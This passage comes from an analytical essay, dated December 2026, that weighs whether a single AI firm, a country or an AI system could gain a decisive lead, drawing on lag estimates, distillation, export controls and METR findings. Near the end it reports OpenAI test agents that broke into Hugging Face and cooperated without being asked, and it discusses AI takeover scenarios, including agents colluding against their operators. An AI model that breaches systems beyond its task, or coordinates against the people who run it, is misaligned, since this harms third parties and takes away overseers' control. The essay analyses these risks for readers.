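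The acceleration also allows a first test of whether lags shrink as progress speeds up. If Hanson is right, doubling the pace should cut a three-month lag to about six weeks. *AI 2027* assumes the lag stays about the same. Epoch AI's overall estimate of the lag rose from three months to four. On Raschka's fixed index, the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind when it came out in January 2025, Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in July 2026, and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind at its release and 93 a month later. So the lag may have fallen somewhat since early 2025, but it has not halved since late 2025.

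This slightly favours *AI 2027*, at least on the lag between countries. The evidence is weak because the chip restrictions would have slowed Chinese developers at any pace of progress. Also, the acceleration is clear only when the comparison includes Anthropic's unreleased models, so the lags between released models may not reflect it yet.

Even if the follower's lag stays fixed, the leader's advantage grows when progress speeds up. Epoch AI puts the four-month lag between the leading model and the best open-weight one at 8 points on its index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that each point raises research productivity by about 9%, so researchers with the leading model would be about twice as productive as those with the open-weight one. The true advantage is probably smaller, because the 9% comes from engineers' own reports. If the leader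 instead gained 16 points in four months, the same calculation would give a fourfold advantage.

### What leaks out and what stays inside

Rivals can learn from a model without stealing it by training their own models on its answers, which is called distillation. Many people in the industry think Chinese companies have made much of their progress this way, though several of the companies deny it. Anthropic described stronger defences against distillation in October, and developers now hide much of the reasoning their models produce before answering. Tom's Hardware reports that this has become a problem for DeepSeek. If Chinese companies fall further behind over the next year while the supply of chips stays the same, that will suggest distillation mattered a great deal.

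Knowledge also spreads when researchers change employers. SemiAnalysis based its prediction about Google partly on the many researchers who had left the teams that train Google's models by trial and error. Despite these departures, Google led the index about two months later. Any company the researchers joined presumably learned something about Google's methods, and leads in other industries have usually eroded this way.

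The AI that companies use internally is harder to judge. When METR wrote its report, Anthropic had several unreleased models, three of which it had finished training between July and October. If the public gets each model two months after Anthropic's own researchers do, a competitor three months behind the best released model would be five months behind the best one in existence. AI companies can also run their models on a far larger scale than their customers can. Peter Wildeford, quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz, estimates that they can use around 10,000 times as much computing power.

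Before the report came out, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the removal in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reprints. He wrote that publishing exactly what was causing the speed-up would reveal commercially sensitive information and could show others how to go faster. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR also said Anthropic's public risk report from August understated the acceleration.

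This is evidence that Anthropic has methods its rivals lack, the first requirement for a single winner. But a description of those methods is worth hiding only if rivals could follow it. If McCandlish is right, a few pages of text could help rivals speed up, and secrets that easy to use tend not to stay secret for long.

Governments and companies also restrict who may use the strongest models. According to an October analysis in Lawfare, the US Commerce Department used export controls in June to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models for almost three weeks, and OpenAI at first limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. One of the withdrawn models was Claude Fable 5, so for a time customers could not use the top-ranked model. In November OpenAI offered GPT-6 Cyber only to approved security customers. PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits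 Cyber Model* reports that the model had found 81 previously unknown serious flaws in the Firefox browser during testing.

Government limits on AI models make it less likely that a company will win, since a government that can order a company to withdraw its best product can probably also stop it from taking power. But they make it more likely that a country will win. If the US government sees every important model first and decides which foreigners may use it, American agencies could have abilities for months that no other country has.

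Those months only help if the other side can't get the same ability elsewhere. Epoch AI found in October that GLM-5.3, a Chinese model anyone can download, could turn published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks for about $1,000 each, before users had received the updates.

### AI systems themselves

No AI system has a lead of its own comparable to Anthropic's or America's. Three competing companies make the strongest models and can switch them off, and the models run on hardware that people own. According to McCandlish's summary, METR found that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

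An incident in July showed that AIs can act together without anyone asking them to. OpenAI was testing its agents' cyber skills when some of them broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR later investigated how the agents had behaved, reasoned and collaborated.

The agents worked together and got past another company's defences, both of which a takeover would require. But they did not gain lasting control of anything, and they all belonged to one company. Christiano's worry about a joint takeover would have more support if agents from competing companies began to cooperate against the people who run them.

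### The three placements on 5 December 2026

On the scale from ordinary to winner-take-all technologies, a single AI firm's lead falls between the ordinary end and the middle, roughly between Watt's steam engine and internet search. No firm today is close to being able to rule. Three companies are within a few points of each other in the public rankings, first place changed twice in two weeks, and customers can soon buy last month's best performance for a fraction of the price. The range extends to the middle because few companies can afford the hardware and an unreleased model could be much better than the publicly ranked ones.

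A country's lead in AI belongs between the middle of the scale and a point somewhat short of the American nuclear monopoly. The United States has the three leading companies and most of the known computing power, and it has shown that it can slow its main rival by restricting chips. But no other country had an atomic bomb for four years after 1945, whereas China has AI that is probably three to nine months behind and that anyone can download. The lead would reach the top of the range if AI sped up research so much that those months became several years' worth of progress.

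An AI system's lead is at the ordinary end of the scale if we consider only what AI systems control today. Yudkowsky's definition requires asking what the technology tends to lead to, and by that test the lead could fall anywhere from the ordinary end to the winner-take-all end. A doubling of the pace of research while people still direct it is weak evidence of what would happen if AI did the research alone. Nobody has observed AI doing so yet, and the arguments about it differ too much to narrow the range.

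| Party | What would move it towards a single winner | What would move it towards ordinary diffusion |
|---|---|---|
| A firm | One company stays ahead on private tests for a year and its lead in months grows | First place keeps changing and the price of the best models falls quickly |
| A country | China's lag passes a year, or stays the same while research becomes several times faster | China's lag on private tests falls below three months, or China makes enough advanced chips of its own |
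| An AI system | AI does most research without people and progress speeds up severalfold, or AIs hold money or computers that people cannot take back | Full automation brings only a small speed-up, and companies reliably detect and stop agents that act without permission |
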